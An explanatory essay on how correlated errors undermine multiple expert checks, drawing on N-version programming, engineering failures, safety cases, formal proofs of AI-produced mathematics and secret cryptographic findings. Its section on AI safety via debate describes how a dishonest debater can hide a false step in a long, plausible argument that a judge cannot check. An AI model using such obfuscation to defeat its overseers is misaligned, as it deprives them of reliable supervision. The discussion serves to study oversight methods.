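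Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that people make independent errors just because they never influenced each other. Two engineers who have never met may have read the same misleading test report or learned the same faulty method, and whatever misled one will probably mislead the other.

Suppose that 10 percent of claims are misleading in this way, and that each expert judges 36 percent of those correctly and 96 percent of the rest, which is still 90 percent overall. A majority of three experts is then right 92.5 percent of the time instead of 97.2 percent. As the leader adds more experts, the majority's accuracy falls back toward 90 percent, because a large group gets nearly every ordinary claim right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

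### Flaws that everyone misses

A leader looking for dangers may not want a majority vote, since one reviewer who finds a real flaw should be enough to stop a project. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of flaws are of a kind that everyone misses, perhaps because the textbooks leave something out. Each reviewer still misses 10 percent of all flaws, so the chance *q* of missing one of the other flaws must satisfy

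0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.1,

which makes *q* about 0.053. If the reviewers miss those other flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a flaw is

0.05 + 0.95*q*³ ≈ 0.0501.

That is about 5 percent, or 50 times the first figure, and no number of similar reviewers can bring it below 5 percent.

| Number of reviewers | All miss a flaw, if misses are independent | All miss a flaw, if everyone misses 5 percent of flaws |
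|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

The second reviewer is well worth paying for, but the third adds almost nothing. A less capable third reviewer with different blind spots would help more. Someone who misses 30 percent of flaws, but is no more likely to miss the kind the first two tend to miss than any other, would cut the 5.3 percent of flaws left by those two to 1.6 percent.

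A leader can't easily find out how many flaws her reviewers would all miss. She can compare two reports to see what only one reviewer found, but a flaw that both missed appears in neither report.

Letting any one reviewer stop a project also stops more safe designs. If each reviewer independently objects to 10 percent of safe designs and misses 10 percent of flawed ones, three reviewers will stop 27 percent of safe designs. With a majority vote, they would stop only 2.8 percent of safe designs, but they would let through 2.8 percent of flawed ones instead of 0.1 percent. Which rule is better depends on how much worse an accident is than a delay.

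### Does a follower's agreement count?

Reviewers can also share errors because they copy each other. Goldman backs up his example of the guru with a proof. Let H be the claim that a span is safe, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that a first and a second engineer believe it. The strength of the first engineer's opinion as evidence is a ratio:

P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not H).

If the engineer calls 90 percent of safe spans safe, but also 10 percent of unsafe ones, the ratio is 9. A leader who began with even odds should now be 90 percent confident. When the second engineer agrees, she multiplies that ratio by another:

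P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

If the second engineer is equally good and worked independently, the second ratio is also 9, and the leader's confidence that the span is safe rises from 90 to about 98.8 percent. If the second engineer blindly follows the first, he agrees whether or not the span is safe, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and her confidence stays at 90 percent. Her confidence also stays at 90 percent if he repeats the first engineer's opinion 80 percent of the time regardless of the truth, since 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1.

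The philosopher David Coady replied that followers often have good reasons for choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of people who trust a weather forecaster because they know his record. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather, so their agreement is some evidence that the forecast is right. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that name, finds this persuasive and discusses its application to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they would know better than the public which colleagues to trust.

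Coady and Goldman can both be right, because a follower can reduce the leader's doubts about the engineer without telling her anything new about the bridge. Suppose the leader thinks the first engineer is equally likely to be the competent one just described or a fraud who calls every span safe. If the engineer calls the bridge safe, her confidence that it is safe rises from 50 percent to only 63 percent. If someone who never follows frauds sides with this engineer, the leader can rule out fraud, and her confidence rises to 90 percent. Ten more followers of the same kind would leave it at 90 percent, because they confirm only that the engineer is competent, and a competent engineer can still be wrong.

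In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes a more general test. If an outsider could have been certain beforehand that two people would agree, their shared opinion should count only once. In one of his examples, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett thinks an outsider should consider the two answers equally likely.

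None of the millions copied anyone, and each did the work competently. So a leader needs to know whether her reviewers used the same method, as well as whether they have talked to each other.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers have directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Related systems with two programs were already controlling wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Reliability estimates for such systems often assume that the programs fail independently.

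In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran each program on a million new cases and compared its answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

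Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about 10 times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot one of the two angles that a straight line can produce. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, as the program by the most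 experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

Supporters of the technique objected, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. They said the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, paid teams of two wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

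In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same case. They also argued that the Los Angeles teams had less freedom to write different programs, since their 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms. Their account is one-sided, but they had good support from a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. That study also found that the programs did not fail independently, even though it used a method much like their critics' and one of those critics took part in the analysis.

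Voting still greatly reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on average seven times in 10,000 cases, while three programs voting together failed about four times in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen further, to about one in a million. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the technique was useless. The experiment used students and one small program, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

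Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to stop programs from failing together. This suggests that a leader would gain little from hiring a second firm that differs from the first only in its software or office routine.

The assumption of independence is hardest to check where safety depends on it most. The FAA's standard for critical systems on airliners allows at most one failure in a billion hours. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would easily meet that standard if they failed independently. But to confirm with 95 percent confidence that the pair meets it, engineers would have to run both programs for about three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years, without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical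 Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be this reliable.

### Four reviews and one magnet

In 2007, a year before the Large Hadron Collider started, one of its magnet units, built by the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, exploded during a test because of a design defect. Johnson quotes Fermilab's director as saying his staff were "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces." The designers had missed the defect, and so had the reviewers in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

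If each review had independently missed 10 percent of flaws, all four would have missed only one flaw in 10,000. That suggests the reviews shared an error, but doesn't prove it. A huge machine offers many chances for a rare miss, and people remember the flaw that got through. Each review may also have been less reliable than it seemed. If each missed half of such flaws, four independent reviews would let through one in 16.

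Language models have made it much cheaper to add more checkers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification, now that AI has made each one cheaper to write. A company could likewise have 100 copies of a model review a safety report. But copies of one model have the same training, so they would probably miss many of the same flaws. Models from different companies may do so too, since they may have learned from much of the same text. If so, their agreement would add little to a single model's review.

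A company could measure how often models miss the same flaws by adapting Knight and Leveson's experiment. It would give several models reports with known flaws, count how often they miss the same ones, and compare that count with what their individual error rates would predict if they erred independently. The leader would then have a much better idea of how much a fifth model adds, though only for the kinds of flaw the company thought to include.

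### How to make checks more independent

Using different methods is the most direct way to avoid shared errors. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, likens 10 identical experts who decide separately to one person who checks the same evidence 10 times. Wright argues that experts with different skills are less likely to agree on something false because they can challenge a claim in more ways.

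That is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the 27 programs are a reason not to expect too much from variety. They differed in structure, algorithms and length, and still failed together on the difficult cases. A second method helps most if it avoids the step that made the first one hard. For example, a load test checks a bridge calculation better than a second calculation would. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on luck to make their backups different.

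A leader can also ask each expert for a written answer before they hear anyone else's, which takes almost no effort and prevents copying. Wright notes that members of expert commissions, such as those that advise the Norwegian and Swedish governments, can feel pressure to agree with a consensus. In Huang's simulation, the simulated scientists became more accurate when they had to gather evidence alone before consulting anyone, which gives some support to collecting answers separately first.

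But the leader should eventually let the experts talk to each other. In one of Wright's examples, two experts can each rule out some of the alternatives to a claim, but they have to talk to discover that together they have ruled out all of them. It makes sense to collect the experts' written answers before they talk.

When experts have to supply numbers, the leader can use structured elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining their estimates. In the Classical Method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organizers know. For each one, they give a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value, say, 95 percent of the time. Experts who do better on the test get more weight in the final estimate.

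Rae and Alexander conclude from their review that suitable elicitation techniques, including combining several experts' judgments, can improve estimates. They found no evidence that complicated ways of processing the answers, such as neural networks, beat simple ones. Researchers were still arguing about the Classical Method 25 years after its introduction. Its critics say the test rewards people who are good at describing their uncertainty, even if they know little about the subject. Roger Cooke, who defends the method, replies that the test is meant to reward judging uncertainty well.

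The evidence is weakest for rare accidents. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk estimates with laypeople's, none of which showed how accurate the estimates were. Combining estimates also can't add something every expert left out. If five engineers all forget that a fire could disable both pumps, the average of their estimates won't account for the fire either.

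A more demanding approach is to have one team make the case for safety and another attack it. Kent recommended this for colliders in 2000, when he understood that analysts often did it for large disasters, and he wrote his own paper as the attacking team. He argued that ordinary scientific habits are poorly suited to this job because researchers reasonably ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right, but the same chance of destroying the Earth is alarming.

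Kent's paper gives an example of what an attacking team can find. Two groups of physicists reviewed the Brookhaven collider using different methods, and both dismissed positively charged strangelets because they repel other nuclei. Kent pointed out that this reasoning might not hold inside the Sun, where gravity could overcome the repulsion and set off a runaway reaction. A spacecraft built with reused detector parts might, in principle, carry a strangelet there. He thought the risk was small and easy to avoid with careful handling, but the reasoning the two reviews shared was questioned only by someone trying to prove them wrong.

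One physicist's paper isn't much evidence that opposed teams work better than ordinary reviews. A team whose job is to find problems will also raise some that don't matter, and the leader will need help telling which ones do. If both teams come from the same small field, they may share its assumptions. Including someone from a neighboring field on the attacking team would be worthwhile, even if that person knows less about the machine.

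## Can verification be divided so that no single expert has to be trusted for the whole?

Three engineers who each check the whole bridge protect a leader against a mistake by one of them. She gets no such protection if one engineer checks the steel, another the soil and another the traffic, because the bridge may fall if any of them is wrong. But she often has to divide the work like this, because nobody knows enough to check everything.

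A physics paper that Hardwig discusses, which has 99 authors, shows how far work can be divided among experts. The experiment, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, measured how often high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups to examine more than two million pictures, in which they found 47 charm events. One of the physicists told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the work. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

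Hardwig describes the result as a chain of reliance. For a bridge, A might know that the steel is sound, and B that the ground is firm. C knows that the span will hold if the steel is sound, and relies on A about the steel. D knows that the bridge will stand if the ground is firm and the span holds, and relies on B and C for those two facts. E, the leader, relies on D. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig thinks we must either accept that D and E can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that only the group knows it.

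Robert Park, another physicist, asks more of co-authors. In *Lessons from the loss of faith*, he argues that scientists must satisfy themselves that a paper is valid before they put their names to it. One of his examples is Victor Ninov, whose paper on a new chemical element, written with 14 co-authors, turned out to rest on fabricated data. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* describes a physics paper with a record 5,154 authors, whose names and affiliations fill 24 of its 33 pages. Nobody could apply Park's rule to a paper like that. But one colleague could have gone through Ninov's raw data, which is much less to ask than having all 14 vouch for everything.

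### Ten parts at 99 percent

Suppose a safety claim has ten parts, all of them necessary, and each has a 99 percent chance of being right. If errors in different parts are independent, the chance that the whole claim is right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

A claim that depends on ten very reliable parts can still be wrong almost one time in ten. With 100 equally reliable parts, it would be wrong more often than right.

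A second checker for each part greatly reduces the errors that remain. Suppose the people who do the work get each part wrong 10 percent of the time, and each checker catches 90 percent of the errors, which the team then corrects. A part is then wrong 1 percent of the time after one check, as above, and 0.1 percent of the time after two independent checks. The last row of the table assumes instead that every checker misses the same 5 percent of errors, as in the earlier example of shared error.

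| Checking | Ten parts all right | 100 parts all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| One checker per part | 90% | 37% |
| Two independent checkers per part | 99% | 90% |
| Two checkers per part who share a blind spot | 95% | 59% |

If a safety claim is divided into ten parts with one checker each, the leader has to trust ten people instead of one. Each checker has less to get right, but a mistake by any of them can make the overall conclusion wrong. With two checkers per part, one checker's mistake gets through only if the other makes it too, but the leader needs 20 people.

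A leader can save money by adding a second checker to the weakest part first. If nine parts are 99.9 percent reliable and one is only 90 percent reliable, the whole is right 89 percent of the time. A second checker on the weak part raises that to 98 percent, while a second checker on each of the other nine would raise it only to 90 percent.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

These figures hold only if the parts fit together. In the standard example of parts that did not fit, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because of mismatched units.

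Mars Climate Orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to slow its spinning flywheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Lockheed Martin, in Denver, ran the spacecraft and supplied a file listing the strength of each push. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California used the file to calculate the spacecraft's position. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the file gave the pushes in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read them as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

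The two teams had a written specification that called for metric units in the file. But the team that wrote the software didn't follow it, and nobody seems to have tested the software from end to end. The navigators had joined shortly before launch and had not taken part in testing.

In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the file, the navigators could see that its figures were too low. They raised the problem by email instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies, and nobody resolved it. Nor had anyone told them about a design decision that made the thrusters fire 10 to 14 times more often than they expected. The spacecraft was also calculating the pushes itself, in the correct units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. Comparing those results with their tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake.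 The spacecraft needed to stay at least 80 kilometers above Mars, and investigators later calculated that it had come within 57 kilometers.

*Martian mayhem* quotes Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, as saying that "the problem here was not the error." He blamed the systems engineering and the checks that should have caught it. The investigators wanted the orbiter's sister mission to appoint a mission systems engineer as a "bridge" between the spacecraft, its instruments and the people on the ground. In Hardwig's chain, C and D have that job. They know how one result bears on the next, though they know no more about steel or soil than A and B do.

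Problems can also be missed when verification is divided between whole fields. Nguyen's *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy* discusses the philosopher Elijah Millgram's argument that practical reasoning is now spread across specialties. The case for a type of reactor shielding might start in particle physics, continue in chemistry and end in nuclear engineering. Millgram fears that people will miss evidence against such a case, because a fact that would worry a chemist may mean nothing to the physicist who comes across it. He wants translators between the fields. Nguyen is less pessimistic and describes a skill called management autonomy, which means treating each field as a closed box and controlling how the boxes connect. A leader could learn to do that without becoming a chemist, but she would need to see how the fields connect.

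### Putting the argument on paper

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A safety case starts with a claim that is either true or false and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Within this structure, "argument" also has a narrower meaning, which is the rule for why the evidence or smaller claims support the claim above them. A good safety case also states its assumptions and lists possible defeaters (ways the argument could fail), with a reason for dismissing each one.

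In an invented example, a university wants to seat 2,000 people on a temporary grandstand for its graduation ceremony. The main claim is that the stand will hold a full audience on Saturday. Three people check the parts of this claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Checker | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience will weigh no more than 160 tonnes | Ticket sales, staff at the stairs | Event manager | People climb on without tickets |
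| The frame can carry 160 tonnes | Calculation and load test | Structural engineer | The crowd jumps in time to music |
| The ground can bear 1.8 tonnes under each of the stand's 100 feet | Soil tests | Ground engineer | Rain softens the soil |

The argument is that 160 tonnes spread over 100 feet is 1.6 tonnes per foot, which is less than the 1.8 the ground can bear, so the stand will hold. All three smaller claims are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the frame weighs another 40 tonnes. The total load is 200 tonnes, or 2 tonnes per foot, which is more than the ground can bear.

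The error is in the step from the frame to the ground, which none of the three checkers was assigned to check. The event manager answers for the audience, the structural engineer for the frame and the ground engineer for the soil, and none of them made a mistake. Anyone assigned to check that step would ask what total weight reaches the soil. Once the argument is on paper, the administrator could ask that too, and then sell fewer than 1,750 tickets or pay for wider plates under the frame's feet.

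She still has to take several things on trust. She can count tickets and divide 200 by 100, but she can't tell whether the soil samples came from the softest part of the lawn or whether the crew built the frame as drawn. The argument also depends on every foot carrying the same weight, which is rarely true. She relies on all three experts to think of every defeater that matters, because she can't tell whether a row is empty because nothing belongs there or because nobody thought of what does.

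Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems make safety cases harder to write. Engineers design an airplane to a specification, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may update the model without notice, and evidence about the old version may no longer apply. After each update, someone has to decide which parts of the product's safety case to check again.

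### Letting a computer check every step

Formal proof is the most thorough way to divide an argument. Mathematicians write each step in a language so exact that a program can check whether it follows from earlier steps. In Lean, a popular language for this, a small core program called the kernel does the checking. The kernel also checks that parts written by different people fit together. If one person proves a result about whole numbers and another tries to use it for fractions, the kernel rejects the step. The check is the same whether the person who wrote a step was careful, careless or dishonest.

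The case of Kepler's conjecture persuaded many mathematicians of the need for this. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 300 pages and a large set of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to 12 referees. After several years, their leader reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the calculations.

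Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, which took more than a decade. He and 21 colleagues described the result in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). They used two proof programs for different parts, so people still had to check that the result from one matched the assumption in the other.

AI has since made the work much faster. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

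If each of 500 articles had a 99 percent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them were sound would be less than 1 percent. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved by another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Multiplying the chances for each part can therefore overstate the risk that a mathematical conclusion is false, because people can often repair a broken step without changing the conclusion. A broken step in a safety argument is more dangerous, because an engineer may already have built something that depends on it.

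### What the computer doesn't check

A formal proof shows that a statement is true, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

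That slip would do no harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to prove a true statement that is weaker than the one people think was proved. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the blogger counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily think so.

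Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The classification's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the most exotic groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof would have failed if a definition had left out a real group, because the theorem would then be false, but it could still have succeeded if a definition had let in something extra, because that would only make the theorem weaker.

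Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, it asked the blogger to look at the 13 million lines of code. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and checking the proof required a 96-core machine, which Anthropic lent. The kernel can have faults too. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a false proof through. A second checking program written by other people is the obvious protection, for the same reason that each part of a safety claim needs two checkers.

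People then have to trust only the definitions, the statement, a small program and the machine that runs it, which is much less than 15,000 pages. But somebody who knows the subject still has to read the definitions. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it, and that subject experts guide the shared libraries of definitions (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

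### The Yang–Mills committee

The same month, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only five physicists could read the proof at first. One was a Nobel laureate, and another had written the official statement of the problem.

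A computer could check the proof, so the committee spent its time on other questions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard one was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." They compared the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as its test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, an omission that no proof checker would detect.

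Five specialists found a gap that the computer could not have found, and they did it without checking every line of the proof. Outsiders still had to trust them, especially while the committee kept the material to itself. Many physicists and mathematicians objected to the secrecy. The committee defended wanting to check the material before releasing any of it, but conceded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. On November 25 it released everything it still had, marked as unassessed.

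A leader will find it more useful to ask, as the committee did, what could still go wrong if the proved statement is true than to ask whether the proof is valid. For example, even if engineers have proved that a valve's software always sends the command to close, the valve could still be rusted open.

### A judge who checks one step

A leader may still be unable to read a formal proof's definitions. Computer scientists have studied how a judge can check an expert's claim without following the whole argument.

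Suppose a color-blind leader holds two balls that look identical to her, and an expert says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The expert has to say whether she swapped them. Someone who can see the difference will always be right, but someone who is bluffing will be right half the time. The chance of a bluffer surviving 20 rounds is

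(1/2)²⁰ ≈ one in a million.

The leader still can't see the colors, but she now has excellent evidence that they differ. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs like this one in the 1980s. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that, roughly, a judge with little time can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The judge doesn't have to trust the expert, and can make the chance of being fooled as small as she likes by asking more questions.

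A version with two experts is closer to how leaders work. Suppose two accountants disagree about the sum of a million numbers. The judge asks the first for the subtotal after 500,000. If the second disputes that subtotal, they disagree about the first half of the numbers. Otherwise, they disagree about the second half. The judge keeps halving the disputed part until, after about 20 rounds, only one addition is left, which she can do herself. She will get the right answer if at least one accountant is honest and competent, and she doesn't need to know which one.

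Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using the same idea to supervise AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They showed that if both debaters argue as well as possible, a judge who can check only the last step can settle the same range of problems as in Shamir's theorem. But the theorem concerns problems with exact rules, and real debaters make mistakes.

Experiments in which people judge a debate between two advisers have been fairly encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. These judges were right 84 percent of the time when two people who had the text argued for different answers, and 74 percent of the time with a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024),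 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed COVID-19 claims about 10 percent more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after talking to one.

In the story experiments, the judges could check whether a quotation really came from the text. A leader who hears two engineers argue about a joint usually has nothing similar to check. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found mixed results for debate on questions such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no text that the judge lacked. A judge who is right 88 percent of the time still gets about one question in eight wrong, which is far too many if each question is about whether a plane can fly.

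Debate also has a weakness that better judges wouldn't fix. Halving the list works because the honest accountant can tell which half contains the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 a case where the honest debater can't. A dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion, so at least one step must be wrong, but every step looks plausible. If there are 100 steps and the honest debater has no idea which is bad, a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but people also say that about long arguments that are correct, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

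In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one debater breaks a claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, without having to find the false one. They proved that an honest debater can win this way, but only when the argument's conclusion doesn't change much if those estimates are slightly off. Many safety arguments may not meet that condition, since a chain of 100 necessary steps is much less likely to hold if each step is 98 percent likely instead of 99.

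### Where proof stops

Leaders can divide the checking of a safety claim most completely when the claim follows from stated assumptions by exact rules. Examples include the claim that a program meets its specification and the arithmetic in LA-602, the study of whether a bomb could ignite the air. A computer could check that energy losses exceed energy production at the reaction rates the study assumed. But experiments are needed to show how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and physicists have to judge whether the study left out a reaction.

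Engineers can still divide that second kind of question among specialists, with two checkers for each, but the checkers will give opinions instead of proofs. No arrangement of checkers can guarantee that a list of dangers is complete. Even with a flawless proof about the winds they considered, the Castle Bravo forecasters could have been wrong about the fallout.

The 737 MAX had both kinds of claim in one system. Boeing could in principle have proved that its software moved the stabilizer exactly as specified, and both airplanes would still have crashed, because the specification relied on one sensor. No proof could have covered the four-second assumption about pilots, because it was a claim about people. But a safety case would have stated it in one line, which any airline pilot could have questioned without reading the software.

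## How did governments act on cryptographic findings that were kept secret?

Sometimes the people who could check a finding aren't allowed to see it. In late 2026, less than a week apart, AI companies announced two sets of discoveries about the codes that protect the internet. Anthropic published the first set in full, with proofs that a computer had checked. Governments acted on the second set, but neither they nor the companies would say which codes were weak.

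Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never shared a secret communicate privately and check each other's digital signatures. It protects things like bank logins and software updates. Future quantum computers could break the public-key methods most widely used until now, so post-quantum standards are designed to replace them with methods that resist such attacks.

### Results that anyone could read

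On November 30 Anthropic released mathematical results that its AI had found about lattices, the structures behind the main post-quantum standards. The most alarming result was a new attack on certain lattice problems. Carrying it out would need a large quantum computer. A computer had checked the proofs, so nobody had to worry about a gap in them, but people still had to judge whether the attack threatened the standards.

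The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, had reported the group's launch only the day before. But Anthropic had given the results to several members on November 16, so those members had already had them for two weeks.

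The group concluded that the new attack would take vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. However, the result showed that enlarging these systems in one way would add less security than cryptographers had believed, and the group expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organizations to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems much more easily. It also told them to build systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly, and urged standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different designs.

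The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics at universities including Stanford, MIT and the National University of Singapore, and a few have ties to companies. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design the schemes behind both standards the group was assessing. NIST (2026), the federal agency that issued the standards, was also judging its own work when it said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident."

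These ties matter less than the designers' ties did in Miami, because any cryptographer who suspected bias could read the papers. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), an outside review published one day after the release, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits also found that the attack did not break lattice-based cryptography. The group also called for alternatives, which people protecting a favorite design would be unlikely to do.

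One part of the report still depended on trust. Anthropic said it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on a second, less efficient type. The group counted this as meaningful evidence for the second type, but a proof checker can't confirm that somebody searched hard and found nothing. That is probably one reason the group asked AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

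### A warning without an algorithm

The second set of findings first became public through a government warning. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA and two other agencies also issued a joint statement that day. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat."

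The NSA's press release, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat." Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). But both can be true. The press release also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If an attack becomes practical in ten years, it will endanger a military plan that must stay secret for twenty years, but not a credit card number that expires in three.

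On December 3 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. As Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and said questions about who made the discovery were "for NSA."

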